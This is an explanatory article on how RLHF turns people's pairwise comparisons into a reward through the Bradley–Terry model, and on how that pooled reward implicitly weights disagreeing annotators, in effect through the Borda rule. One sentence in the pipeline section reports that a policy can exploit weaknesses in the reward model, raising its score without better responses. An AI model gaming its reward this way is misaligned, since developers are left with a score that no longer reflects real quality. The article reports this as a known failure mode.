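# Aggregating people's comparisons of AI responses into a reward, and whose judgements count

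## How comparisons of responses become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of the models' outputs. A developer has a language model write two or more responses to the same prompt, asks people which is better, and fits a numerical score, the reward, so that the responses people tend to choose score higher. The developer then trains the model to write responses that score well. Companies use RLHF for qualities that nobody knows how to specify in a rule, such as helpfulness or tact, because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not define or write themselves.

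The people comparing responses do not always agree. Some misread the question or get tired, and others hold different views about how an AI model ought to behave. The reward still assigns each response only one number, which depends on whom the developer asked, what the developer showed them, and how the fitting combines their answers.

An annotator is anyone whose comparison enters the data, whatever the reason for asking them. The panel is the set of annotators a developer asked.

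### One prompt through the pipeline

Training starts from a model that has learned to predict text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes what became the standard pipeline, used for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The researchers first trained the model to imitate contractors' responses to about 13,000 prompts, then collected comparisons of responses.

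*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that, as of its last update, the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator chose the second response. The comparison consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, but not the annotator's reason, which could have been accuracy, caution or length.

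To turn such choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model. Call the two responses A and B, and let r(A) and r(B) be their scores. The win probability P(A over B), meaning the share of a population that would choose A over B, is then

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance is 73%. It rises to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so each extra point multiplies the odds in A's favour by about 2.7. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change any prediction, because only the gaps matter. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set the zero by convention at the average score of the responses their contractors had written. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so no comparison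 tests whether a 3 on one prompt is better than a 1 on another.

Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the training software computes a logistic loss,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and adjusts the scores to bring the total down. If the two responses about the president start with equal scores, the loss is 0.69. If the Ramaphosa response is already two points ahead, the loss is 0.13 and the adjustment is small. If it is two points behind, the loss is 2.13 and the adjustment is large.

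Suppose 100 annotators judged one pair and 73 of them chose A. The loss is lowest when the reward gap is about 1, where the predicted share choosing A matches the observed 73%. Developers seldom collect that many judgments of one pair. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons, but to save money they collected only one contractor's judgment for most comparisons. A single judgment can't show how annotators would split on a pair, so the estimated gap depends on how annotators chose between similar responses elsewhere.

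A reward model extrapolates from people's comparisons to score any response to any prompt, including responses nobody has judged. To build one, engineers take a language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons from four-fifths of their annotators at a time, the models predicted those annotators' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining annotators' choices 69.6% of the time.

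The last stage needs no annotators. The policy, meaning the model seen as a set of probabilities over responses to each prompt, writes a response to a new prompt. The reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Without some restraint this tends to go wrong because, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy can drift far from the starting model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model, so the score rises while the responses get no better.

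Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: take the responses the policy now writes, and average the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was at the start. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the objective as

maximise: average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

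Here β is the optimisation strength, and a larger β pushes the policy harder towards high scores. (Ouyang and colleagues use β for the weight on the penalty, which is the inverse of the optimisation strength.) If training finds the exact optimum, each response's starting probability is multiplied by e^(β × r), and the results are rescaled to sum to one.

The choice of β matters a great deal when annotators disagree. Consider only two responses, which the starting model wrote equally often and whose scores differ by 1. At β = 1, the trained policy writes the better-scoring one 73% of the time, which equals its win probability. At β = 5, it writes that response more than 99% of the time, so the 27% who preferred the other response have almost no effect on what the model does, even though the comparisons are the same in both cases.

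Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative, fits the policy to the comparisons without training a separate reward model. It makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

### From handwriting samples to language models

The mathematics is about a century old. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone noted that a person comparing the same two handwriting samples on different occasions does not always give the same answer, and he used the frequency of each answer to place the samples on a scale. In a paper that bibliographies date to 1928 or 1929, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed what is now called the Bradley–Terry formula to rate chess players who had not all played each other equally often. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, the field was then mostly inactive for some 25 years, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published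 the formula again in 1952, may not have known of Zermelo's paper. They were interested in taste tests, and Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* (1982) explains that people judge tastes and smells more easily a few samples at a time. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula from the axiom that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on what else is on offer. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty such derivations and notes that Thurstone's version, which uses the bell curve, usually fits data about as well.

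In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the formula to training neural networks. Their annotators watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They picked the better clip, declared a tie, or said they could not compare the two, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour that is hard to reward with a hand-written function. Other researchers applied the method to summarising text, and in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues applied it to a wide range of instructions. Their annotators preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

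### Human comparisons in 2026

People's comparisons are now one training signal among several. When a task has a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem or a program that must pass tests, developers can reward the correct result directly. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert says developers turn to preferences when no right answer exists, as with two poems about a goldfish. He says almost everyone still trains on pairs with one response marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

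Developers produce some of those pairs without human annotators. For example, a developer can ask a model to describe the ocean twice, once with an instruction to use only lowercase letters, and mark the lowercase description as chosen. A few lines of code can check that it is lowercase. Lambert reports that in narrow domains like this one, such synthetic pairs can work better than pairs that someone has judged for quality. A language model can also compare the responses in place of a human annotator, often by applying written principles. Liu and colleagues count this technique, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, among the recent extensions of RLHF.

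Written principles have a larger role than they did in 2022. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a public document that sets out how the company intends its models to behave. OpenAI trains its models towards this behaviour and evaluates them against it. The document contains fixed rules, defaults that users can override, and decision rubrics, which list considerations to weigh in unclear cases. OpenAI adds that no single method teaches all of this behaviour.

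In one of the document's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The document calls for a response that sets out the plan and treats first asking the user to justify the venture ethically as a violation. A panel might well have disagreed about which response was better. OpenAI settled the question by writing down an answer, which at least lets outsiders see it and object. But writing down principles does not remove the problem of combining views. As Halpern and colleagues point out, a set of principles for an AI model is itself produced by aggregation, and somebody still has to use discretion when two principles conflict.

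It is hard to know from outside how much each of these signals contributes to any particular commercial model. Lambert calls the path from written specification to data to behaviour largely unaudited. There is still demand for human judgement. Arena, which grew out of a public website where visitors vote between two models' responses, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of starting to sell such tests to companies.

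### What a developer decides before fitting anything

Developers rarely publish the details of how they collect comparisons. InstructGPT remains a useful case because Ouyang and colleagues were open about whose preferences they trained it on.

Developers have to decide whom to ask for comparisons. They can hire annotators for their skill, ask stakeholders (people whom the model's behaviour affects, or their representatives), or recruit a public sample (a panel drawn to resemble a stated population). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. It selected them partly for how often they agreed with the researchers, but later projects have asked very different people.

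The prompts came mainly from OpenAI's customers, and more than 96% of the data was in English. For most of the project, those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. Annotators judge only responses to the prompts they are given, so their comparisons can't express their views on questions the prompts don't raise.

Comparisons are also limited by the responses on offer. If both responses to a moral question take the same side, comparing them can't show how much support the other side has. Most of the responses in the InstructGPT comparisons came from OpenAI's own partly trained models. Christiano and colleagues had instead picked the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most, hoping to learn more from each judgement. On some tasks, they found that this made the results worse.

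The result of a comparison also depends on what annotators are asked. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user in the training data, but asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could reasonably prefer different responses under those two instructions. The answer format matters too. Anthropic's early annotators used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to favour one response, while other developers allow ties.

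Counting every comparison equally still weights annotators by how many they complete, so one who completes 2,000 has twenty times the influence of one who completes 100. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when text particularly affects a minority group, developers might give more weight to annotators from that group. They also say they are not claiming that their contractors, their customers or they themselves are the right source of preferences.

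### Measurements or votes

A win probability of 73% becomes a score gap of 1 no matter why 27% of people chose the other response. Halpern and colleagues describe two ways to interpret such a split, and the choice between them affects nearly every conclusion about the reward.

One approach is to treat comparisons as noisy measurements of a single truth. This fits the question about the South African president: an annotator who chose "Jacob Zuma" made a mistake, and more annotators, or more careful ones, would bring the estimate closer to the right answer. Thurstone's theory began with one observer whose judgement fluctuates. He thought it safe to extend the theory to a group only if the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of a sample. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for error in their model, assuming that annotators answer at random 10%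 of the time.

The other view is that comparisons are votes by people who disagree. This fits the tobacco company example better, because someone who wants the model to raise ethical questions first has not misperceived anything. Asking a thousand more people would measure the disagreement more precisely but would not reduce it. On this view, the score is the result of an election, and the loss function implicitly sets the voting rule.

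Ouyang and colleagues found that their training annotators agreed about 73% of the time. The disagreements could come from people applying the same standard carelessly or from people carefully applying different ones, so the agreement rate does not settle which view is right.

Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper already contained a small case of this. Two judges tasted roast pork from pigs raised on three diets, and each judge compared every pair of diets five times. Bradley gives the number of comparisons that each diet won:

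| Diet | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

When the two judges' results are combined, the judges seem unreliable and the three roasts seem similar. Bradley's statistical test on the combined data found little difference between the diets. But the judges' separate results show that they had different tastes, since the diet Judge 1 liked least was Judge 2's favourite. The standard reward model in RLHF is a pooled reward, a single score fitted to many annotators' comparisons with no record of who made which, so its developers have only the combined results to work from.

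## What a Bradley–Terry score means for one person and for many

A Bradley–Terry score estimates the odds that response A is chosen over response B. For one person, those odds describe how often that person would choose A if they could judge the pair afresh many times, while for a panel they describe what share of members would choose A. The formula is the same, but the argument for it is much weaker when the panel's members hold different views.

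### One person who wavers

Suppose a person has a utility u(A) for each response A, which is how good the response is to them on their own scale. On any one reading they perceive u(A) + ε(A), where ε(A) is noise from mood, attention or which paragraph they happened to read carefully. They choose whichever response seems better at that moment.

If the noise follows a bell curve, this is Thurstone's model. The Bradley–Terry model instead uses noise from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell with a longer tail on the high side. The chance that this noise falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Hamilton and colleagues describe a motivation that Thompson and Singh gave in 1967, treating a sensation as the result of many small stimuli. The noise approaches a bell curve if the sensation is the average of the stimuli, but if it is the largest of them, the noise approaches a Gumbel distribution for many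 common kinds of stimulus.

The derivation takes a few lines. Suppose A's perceived value is x. The chance that B's perceived value is lower is exp(−e^(u(B) − x)). The density of A's perceived value at x is e^(u(A) − x) × exp(−e^(u(A) − x)). Multiplying the two and integrating over every possible x gives

P(A over B) = ∫ e^(u(A) − x) × exp(−(e^u(A) + e^u(B)) × e^(−x)) dx = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)).

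Dividing top and bottom by e^u(A) turns this into σ(u(A) − u(B)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with utility as the score.

The formula assumes that the noise is independent, so that whatever inflates A on this reading has no bearing on B, and that it has the same spread for every response. A steadier person has less noise. To account for this, the formula becomes σ(η(u(A) − u(B))), where η is choice sharpness, or how reliably the person picks the response with the higher utility. The fitted score is then η times the utility, and comparisons alone can't separate η from the utility.

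### What the formula implies

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine it. In the Bradley–Terry model, only differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt are identifiable. A reward model's scores for each prompt still have an overall level, but the comparisons did not determine it.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that the mathematics also allows comparisons between responses to different prompts. They prove, under assumptions about how quality varies, that annotators should judge such pairs more accurately on average, because the gaps in quality tend to be larger. These comparisons would also put scores for different prompts on a common scale. It is less clear what an annotator would be judging if asked whether an answer about tax is better than an answer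 about grief.

The model also implies that odds multiply along a chain, or equivalently that log-odds add. If A's odds against B are 3 to 1, and B's odds against C are 2 to 1, then A's odds against C must be 6 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues credit I. J. Good with deriving the model from this rule in 1955. Conversely, any set of win probabilities (other than 0% and 100%) that obeys the rule on every chain comes from some set of Bradley–Terry scores. The rule is demanding because n responses have n(n − 1)/2 separate win probabilities, and the model generates them all from n − 1 numbers (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). For nine responses, it generates 36 probabilities from 8 numbers.

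A weaker condition follows from the chain rule. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. Statisticians call this strong stochastic transitivity. Thurstone's model also satisfies it, as does any model in which the win probability rises with the difference in scores.

Finally, the odds between two responses do not depend on what else is available. This is Luce's axiom, often called independence from irrelevant alternatives. When annotators only ever see two responses, no others are available, so the axiom instead requires that A's odds against C, divided by B's odds against C, be the same for every response C.

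### Whether a single inconsistent judge satisfies them

The limit on what can be identified applies to any judge, because choosing between responses to the same prompt doesn't show how scores compare across prompts. The other two implications could fail for a single person.

Suppose response B is a copy of response A with one spelling mistake, and C takes a quite different approach that the judge likes about equally. The judge picks A over B 99% of the time, because the mistake is the only difference and it is easy to see. Against C, both A and B win about half the time. Under the chain rule, A would also beat C about 99% of the time. The rule fails because the noise is not independent. A mood that favours A's approach favours B's just as much, so it cancels when the judge compares the two.

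Psychologists have found such failures. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* reports that a review by Rieskamp and colleagues found many violations of strong stochastic transitivity but little evidence against the weak form, which requires only that A beat C at least half the time. Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022), in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, note that Regenwetter and colleagues also found little evidence against transitivity when they reanalysed published results with better statistics. So a single judge probably has something like a stable ordering, but the spacing between scores is more doubtful. Much of this evidence comes from choices between things like lotteries, and people may compare paragraphs of text differently.

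Luce's axiom fits people's choices less well when they have three or more options. As *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* recounts, Tversky showed in the 1970s that adding an option similar to one of the originals shifts the odds between the original options. Huber, Payne and Puto later found that adding a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of the originals, can even raise the share of people choosing the original it resembles. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* concludes that effects like these rule out any model in which choices depend only on one fixed value for each option.

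The same problem also arises when developers use a language model as the judge. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested language models' choices for strong stochastic transitivity and found significant violations in every combination of model and dataset. The paper treats this condition as a property of all random utility models, which is too broad, because it can fail when the noise is correlated or when several kinds of chooser are mixed together. The paper argues that several hidden orderings predict the choices better than one, so a single AI judge can resemble a panel whose members disagree.

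The Bradley–Terry model fits only judges who are inconsistent in one particular way, so it doesn't fit a perfectly consistent judge either. If someone picks A over B every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

### Averaging over people who disagree

The Bradley–Terry model can still hold when people disagree. According to Sun and colleagues, a developer who applies it to a panel assumes that every response has one underlying utility, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that these biases are independent Gumbel draws for every response. Each annotator can then be entirely consistent, with all the variation coming from who is asked. This is mathematically the same as one person whose judgement wavers, except that the variation is between people instead of between moments.

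The Bradley–Terry model's weak point is its independence assumption. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the assumption with a language model that recommends dinner recipes, where each recipe has a base appeal and each person adds a private quirk. The assumption holds only if you can't predict a person's quirk about roast lamb from their quirk about beef stew. It fails for vegetarians, who object to both dishes for the same reason. Moral and political views cause the same problem, since someone who dislikes one paternalistic response will probably dislike the next.

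When people differ systematically, the win probability is an average over kinds of people. If a share w(k) of the panel belongs to kind k, with utilities u(k, ·), then

P(A over B) = Σ w(k) × σ(u(k, A) − u(k, B)).

Each term obeys the chain rule, but the average generally does not. Suppose half the panel has utilities of 4 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, and the other half is indifferent among the three and chooses at random.

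| Comparison | Half with a view | Indifferent half | Whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| B over C | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| A over C | 98% | 50% | 74% |

A's odds against B are 2.23 to 1, and so are B's against C. By the chain rule, we multiply these odds to get about 5 to 1, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%. The indifferent half of the panel gives every response half its votes, so no response can win more than 75% of this panel's votes. Yet multiplying odds like these along a longer chain would bring the prediction arbitrarily close to 100%.

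The error depends on how strong the views are. If the first half's utilities were 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the model would predict 55.0% for A over C, and the true figure would be 54.9%. For small gaps in utility, σ is almost a straight line, so averaging the probabilities gives nearly the same result as averaging the utilities. The model fits poorly when some people feel strongly and others do not, or when strong views conflict.

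Which half an annotator belongs to is a hidden context, meaning that it affects the comparison but is not an input to the reward model. *MiCRo* (2025), which fits several reward functions to one dataset, starts from the same kind of average and lets the shares vary with the prompt. Fang and colleagues warn that such mixtures are notoriously hard to analyse.

Bradley–Terry scores can also perfectly fit the combined data from people with opposing preferences. If half the panel has utilities of 4, 2 and 0 for three responses, and the other half has 0, 2 and 4, every comparison splits evenly. Equal scores for all three responses then reproduce the data exactly, so the panel looks indifferent even though every member has strong preferences.

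### When annotators see more than two responses

Xu and colleagues consider three responses that guess a person's favourite pet, "dog", "cat" and "feline". Suppose half of people love dogs and half love cats. Between "dog" and "cat" the vote is even, so they get equal scores, and so do "cat" and "feline". The natural extension of the Bradley–Terry model to three options then gives each a third of the choices. But dog lovers still choose "dog", so "dog" actually gets half the choices, and "cat" and "feline" get a quarter each.

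Misjudging those shares can reverse a learned reward. Suppose 60% of people like two near-identical responses and the other 40% like a third. If annotators pick a favourite from all three, the two popular responses get 30% each and the third gets 40%, so the fit scores the third higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If annotators compare the responses in pairs instead, the fit scores each popular response above the third by ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

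Xu and colleagues reproduced the reversal with a real reward model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and GPT-4, standing in for the annotators, preferred the fuller GPT-4 answers about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When each query instead contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50%. Xu and colleagues say the flaw is not pronounced in the usual pairwise pipeline. It can occur elsewhere, for example when a model drafts several replies for a customer-service worker who sends one of them. The InstructGPT rankings avoid this particular error because Ouyang and colleagues broke them into pairs.

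Social choice theory has an axiom with the same name, which requires a group's choice between two options to depend only on how its members compare those two. Luce's axiom concerns the odds of a choice, and a developer who assumes it can still violate the social one. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) trained policies on synthetic preferences over two responses, and RLHF almost always produced the one the majority preferred. After the researchers added a third response, RLHF almost always produced the other of the original two. A single set of scores is fitted to all the comparisons, so comparisons with the third response can reverse the order of the first two.

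### What fitting recovers when the model is wrong

Most theory starts by assuming that true scores exist. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the recorded comparisons instead. Write N(A, B) for how frequently the data contain A as winner and B as loser on a given prompt. Their central object, the conditional preference distribution, is the share of A–B comparisons that A won:

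ω(A over B) = N(A, B) / (N(A, B) + N(B, A)).

This exists for any pair that someone compared, whatever produced the choices. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce it exactly if and only if there is a positive number h for each response such that

N(A, B) / N(B, A) = h(A) / h(B)

for every compared pair. The score is then the logarithm of h. In the worked example, h(A)/h(B) and h(B)/h(C) would both have to be 2.23, which makes h(A)/h(C) about 4.97. The data give 2.86, so no such numbers exist.

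They also identify a way of producing data that guarantees the factorisation. If, for each prompt, a developer draws winners from one distribution and losers independently from another, the model holds exactly, and a response's score is the logarithm of how many times more common it is among winners than among losers. Developers can do this by using a "good" generator for the chosen responses and a "bad" one for the rejected responses. Lambert's lowercase descriptions of the ocean come close to this design. The model fits such data well because of how the two generators produced it, so the fit is no evidence of whether people agree.

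Conversely, if Bradley–Terry scores reproduce the preferences, then some independent process would yield the same preferences, but the actual data need not have come from one. For example, if a prompt has only two responses and annotators compare them many times, knowing the winner tells you the loser, so the two are completely dependent. Yet a Bradley–Terry model fits any split between them short of unanimity. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence as a warning sign, for instance when someone made the winner by editing the loser. It is only a warning sign because the model can still fit dependent data perfectly.

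Their result about fitting matters most for a divided panel. They group the records in which A beat B with those in which B beat A. The logistic loss on each group then splits into two parts. One measures how evenly annotators divided on that pair, and no choice of scores can change it. The other is the KL divergence between the actual split and the predicted split. So, up to constants,

loss = Σ over pairs (how often annotators compared the pair) × KL(actual split ‖ predicted split).

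Minimising the loss finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data, weighting each pair by how often annotators compared it. If some Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, and the reward model is flexible enough to express it, training on unlimited data will recover it on the compared pairs. Otherwise, the developer gets a compromise that can't match the preference rates for all of those pairs.

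In the worked example, with all three pairs compared equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward puts neighbouring responses 0.63 apart. It predicts 65% for A over B and for B over C, where the true figure is 69%, and 78% for A over C, where the true figure is 74%. The 0.63 gap matches neither half of the panel, whose utility gaps are 2 and 0, nor the average of 1. If nobody had compared A with C, the fit would have matched both 69% figures and predicted 83% for A over C. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that, whenever no Bradley–Terry model is right, the best-fitting reward depends on which responses the developer sampled.

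More data does not remove the error. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two populations with the same nearest Bradley–Terry scores, one that follows the model and one that does not. As they increased the sample from 128 comparisons to 131,072, the learned scores approached those scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted win probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the population that follows the model, and from 10.2 to 6.6 for the other. No set of scores could remove all of that remaining 6.6-point error.

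### Testing the fit

To check the model, a developer needs three or more responses to the same prompt, with every pair judged enough times to estimate how opinion splits. Ordinary preference data rarely includes this. Sun and colleagues report that each response in a typical dataset appears in only one comparison. Such data can't test the chain rule, because each response could be given a score that fits whatever the annotators chose.

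When comparisons form a loop, the simplest check is to add up the log-odds around it. In the worked example, A against B gives 0.80, B against C gives 0.80 and C against A gives −1.05. The total is 0.55, but the Bradley–Terry model requires zero. By the usual large-sample approximation, a developer would need about 375 judgements of each pair, or some 1,100 for this one prompt, to have an 80% chance of detecting a discrepancy of that size at the 5% significance level. A developer could collect that many for a few dozen carefully chosen prompts, but not for a whole training set.

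For larger sets of responses, *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) separates the part of the data that score differences can explain from the cyclic part. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a formal test of whether a dataset conforms to the model. Testing only for strong stochastic transitivity would be too lenient, because the worked example passes that test (74% is more than 69%). *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) proves that any general test of Luce's axiom with a low worst-case error needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of alternatives, which makes such a test infeasible for long lists of responses.

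Developers can also test whether a richer model predicts better. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) adds a component that allows cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, its model scored 74.51% and Bradley–Terry scored 73.53%. The small gain is some evidence that cycles are not a large problem in data of that kind. But accuracy measures only how often a model picks the favoured response, so a model can score well even if it gets the size of every majority wrong.

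None of these tests would detect the split in the panel whose two halves have exactly opposite utilities, because its data fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Finding the split requires a record of who made each comparison.

### Whether a wrong model can still rank well

Sun and colleagues argue that because a reward is meant to find good responses, it only needs to rank them correctly, and developers don't need accurate probabilities from the model. If a developer generates ten responses and keeps the one with the highest score, any reward that puts them in the right order will select the same one, even if its probabilities are wrong. They prove that a reward that agrees with annotators' choices often enough will also mostly agree with the true order, provided that annotators are right at least half the time and more often when the gap in quality is large. In their experiments, which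 covered more than 12,000 training runs, ordinary classifiers trained to predict from a response alone whether it won its comparison also worked as rewards.

This is a good reply in many cases, including the worked example. The fitted scores are wrong about all three win probabilities, but they rank A above B above C, the order that everyone with a view agrees on. A developer who only wants the best response can still use the scores to find it.

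That argument is less convincing when training uses the gaps between rewards as well as their order. Doubling every gap has the same effect as halving β, the weight on the KL penalty. Two rewards that rank responses identically can therefore produce quite different policies. One policy may still give the less popular response regularly, while the other almost never does.

A misspecified fit can also get the direction of an average preference wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a population choosing among four responses, two of each of two kinds. The log-odds, averaged over pairs that mix the two kinds, favour the first kind, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores give the second kind the higher average reward. The example shows that there is no general guarantee that the fitted scores will preserve the direction. It is artificial and its preferences contain a cycle,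 so it is little evidence of how often such reversals happen in practice.

The argument also relies on a true order for the reward to preserve. Sun and colleagues assume this order comes from a single underlying utility, which annotators perceive imperfectly. That assumption suits a question with a correct answer. But if half the panel ranks A above B and the other half ranks B above A, for reasons they would stand by, the right order is undefined until someone chooses a rule for combining the two rankings.

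## The voting rule inside a pooled reward

Fitting a reward with the Bradley–Terry loss implicitly applies the Borda rule, provided that the fit can give each response any score. It then ranks the responses by Borda score, which is a response's average win probability against the others on the list. An and Du point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) that this happens even when designers intend to stay neutral about how to combine people's views.

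Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the rule for elections in the eighteenth century. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival the voter ranks lower. The Borda score is a candidate's total points divided by both the number of voters and the number of rivals.

### Why the fit follows the Borda score

The proof applies to one prompt and a fixed list of responses. It assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons, and so knows every win probability exactly. It also assumes that the comparisons cover all pairs equally often, and that the fit can set each response's score independently of the rest. It holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is false, and however much the annotators disagree.

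For a single pair, the average loss is

−P(A over B) × log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − P(B over A) × log σ(r(B) − r(A)).

If the fit raises r(A) slightly, this loss changes at the rate σ(r(A) − r(B)) − P(A over B), which is the predicted win probability minus the actual one. A's score affects every pair that includes A, so the total effect is the sum of these differences over all of A's rivals. At the lowest loss the sum must be zero, because otherwise a small change in r(A) would lower the loss further. So, summing over every rival X,

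Σ σ(r(A) − r(X)) = Σ P(A over X).

The fitted scores predict the correct total number of wins for each response, even if the prediction for every pair of responses is wrong. This identity comes from Zermelo's work on rating chess players.

Adding a comparison of A with itself adds σ(0) = ½ to both sides. The left side becomes f(r(A)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(X)) over all the responses, including A. The same f applies to every response and increases with t, so one response gets a higher reward than another exactly when it has more wins. All the responses have the same number of rivals, so more wins means a higher Borda score.

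Halpern and colleagues trace the result's history. Zermelo and several people who rediscovered the identity assumed that the win probabilities followed a Bradley–Terry model. Anderson, Dandurova, Falk and Yeganova stated the ranking result in nearly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, then applied it to RLHF, treating who the annotator is as one of many possible hidden contexts.

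If one response wins every comparison, no finite set of scores fits best, as with a perfectly consistent judge. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on the squared scores, which guarantees a single best fit and leaves the ranking result intact. The assumption that pairs are sampled evenly matters more, because if the developer compares some pairs more often than others, the totals in Zermelo's identity become weighted and the order can change.

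Siththaranjan and colleagues used a simulation to check that a trained model behaves as the theorem predicts. The options were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility was the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, it was either twice the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss. Average utility keeps rising past 0.8, but the Borda score drops there from 0.9 to 0.45, because half the time the options from 0.8 upwards lose to every option below 0.8. The learned scores closely followed the Borda score.

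### A Condorcet winner in second place

Suppose a user asks for a satirical speech about a politician. Response A is a biting speech, response B is a gentle one, and response C declines to write anything. Sixty percent of the panel rank them A, B, C. The other 40% rank them B, C, A, since they would rather have a refusal than the biting speech.

A is the Condorcet winner because a 60% majority prefers it to each of B and C. Its Borda score is the average of those two shares, 0.6. B gets 40% of the votes against A and all of them against C, so its Borda score is 0.7. C's score is 0.2. The fitted rewards are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, so B ranks first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* gives an example with the same pattern, in which five people choose among three colours.

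| Comparison | Actual share | Share the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, and the one for A over B is on the wrong side of 50%. The totals still match, as Zermelo's identity requires. For example, A's two figures add up to 120% in both columns.

Training then enlarges B's lead. If the starting model writes the three responses equally often, the trained policy at β = 1 writes B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. At β = 5 it writes B 82% of the time and A 18%, although most of the panel prefers A to B.

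Whether this is a bad result depends on what the developer wants from a default answer. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable options. In the example, 40% rank the biting speech last and nobody ranks the gentle one last. If the model has to treat all its users alike, a response that everyone finds tolerable is a reasonable choice.

The usual complaint is that the same preference for broad appeal rewards blandness. Some people tend to rank distinctive responses first and others last, so an inoffensive response that is most people's second choice can overtake them. This doesn't establish that any particular commercial model is bland for this reason.

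The other objection is that Borda can overrule large majorities. Suppose a share m of the panel ranks A first and B second, and everyone else ranks B first and A last. A's Borda score is m. Everyone ranks B above every response other than A, so with n responses B's score is (n − 1 − m)/(n − 1), which is higher than m whenever m is below (n − 1)/n. With three responses, B wins unless at least two-thirds of the panel prefers A. With nine, the most that Ouyang and colleagues asked a contractor to rank, B wins even if 88% of the panel prefers A.

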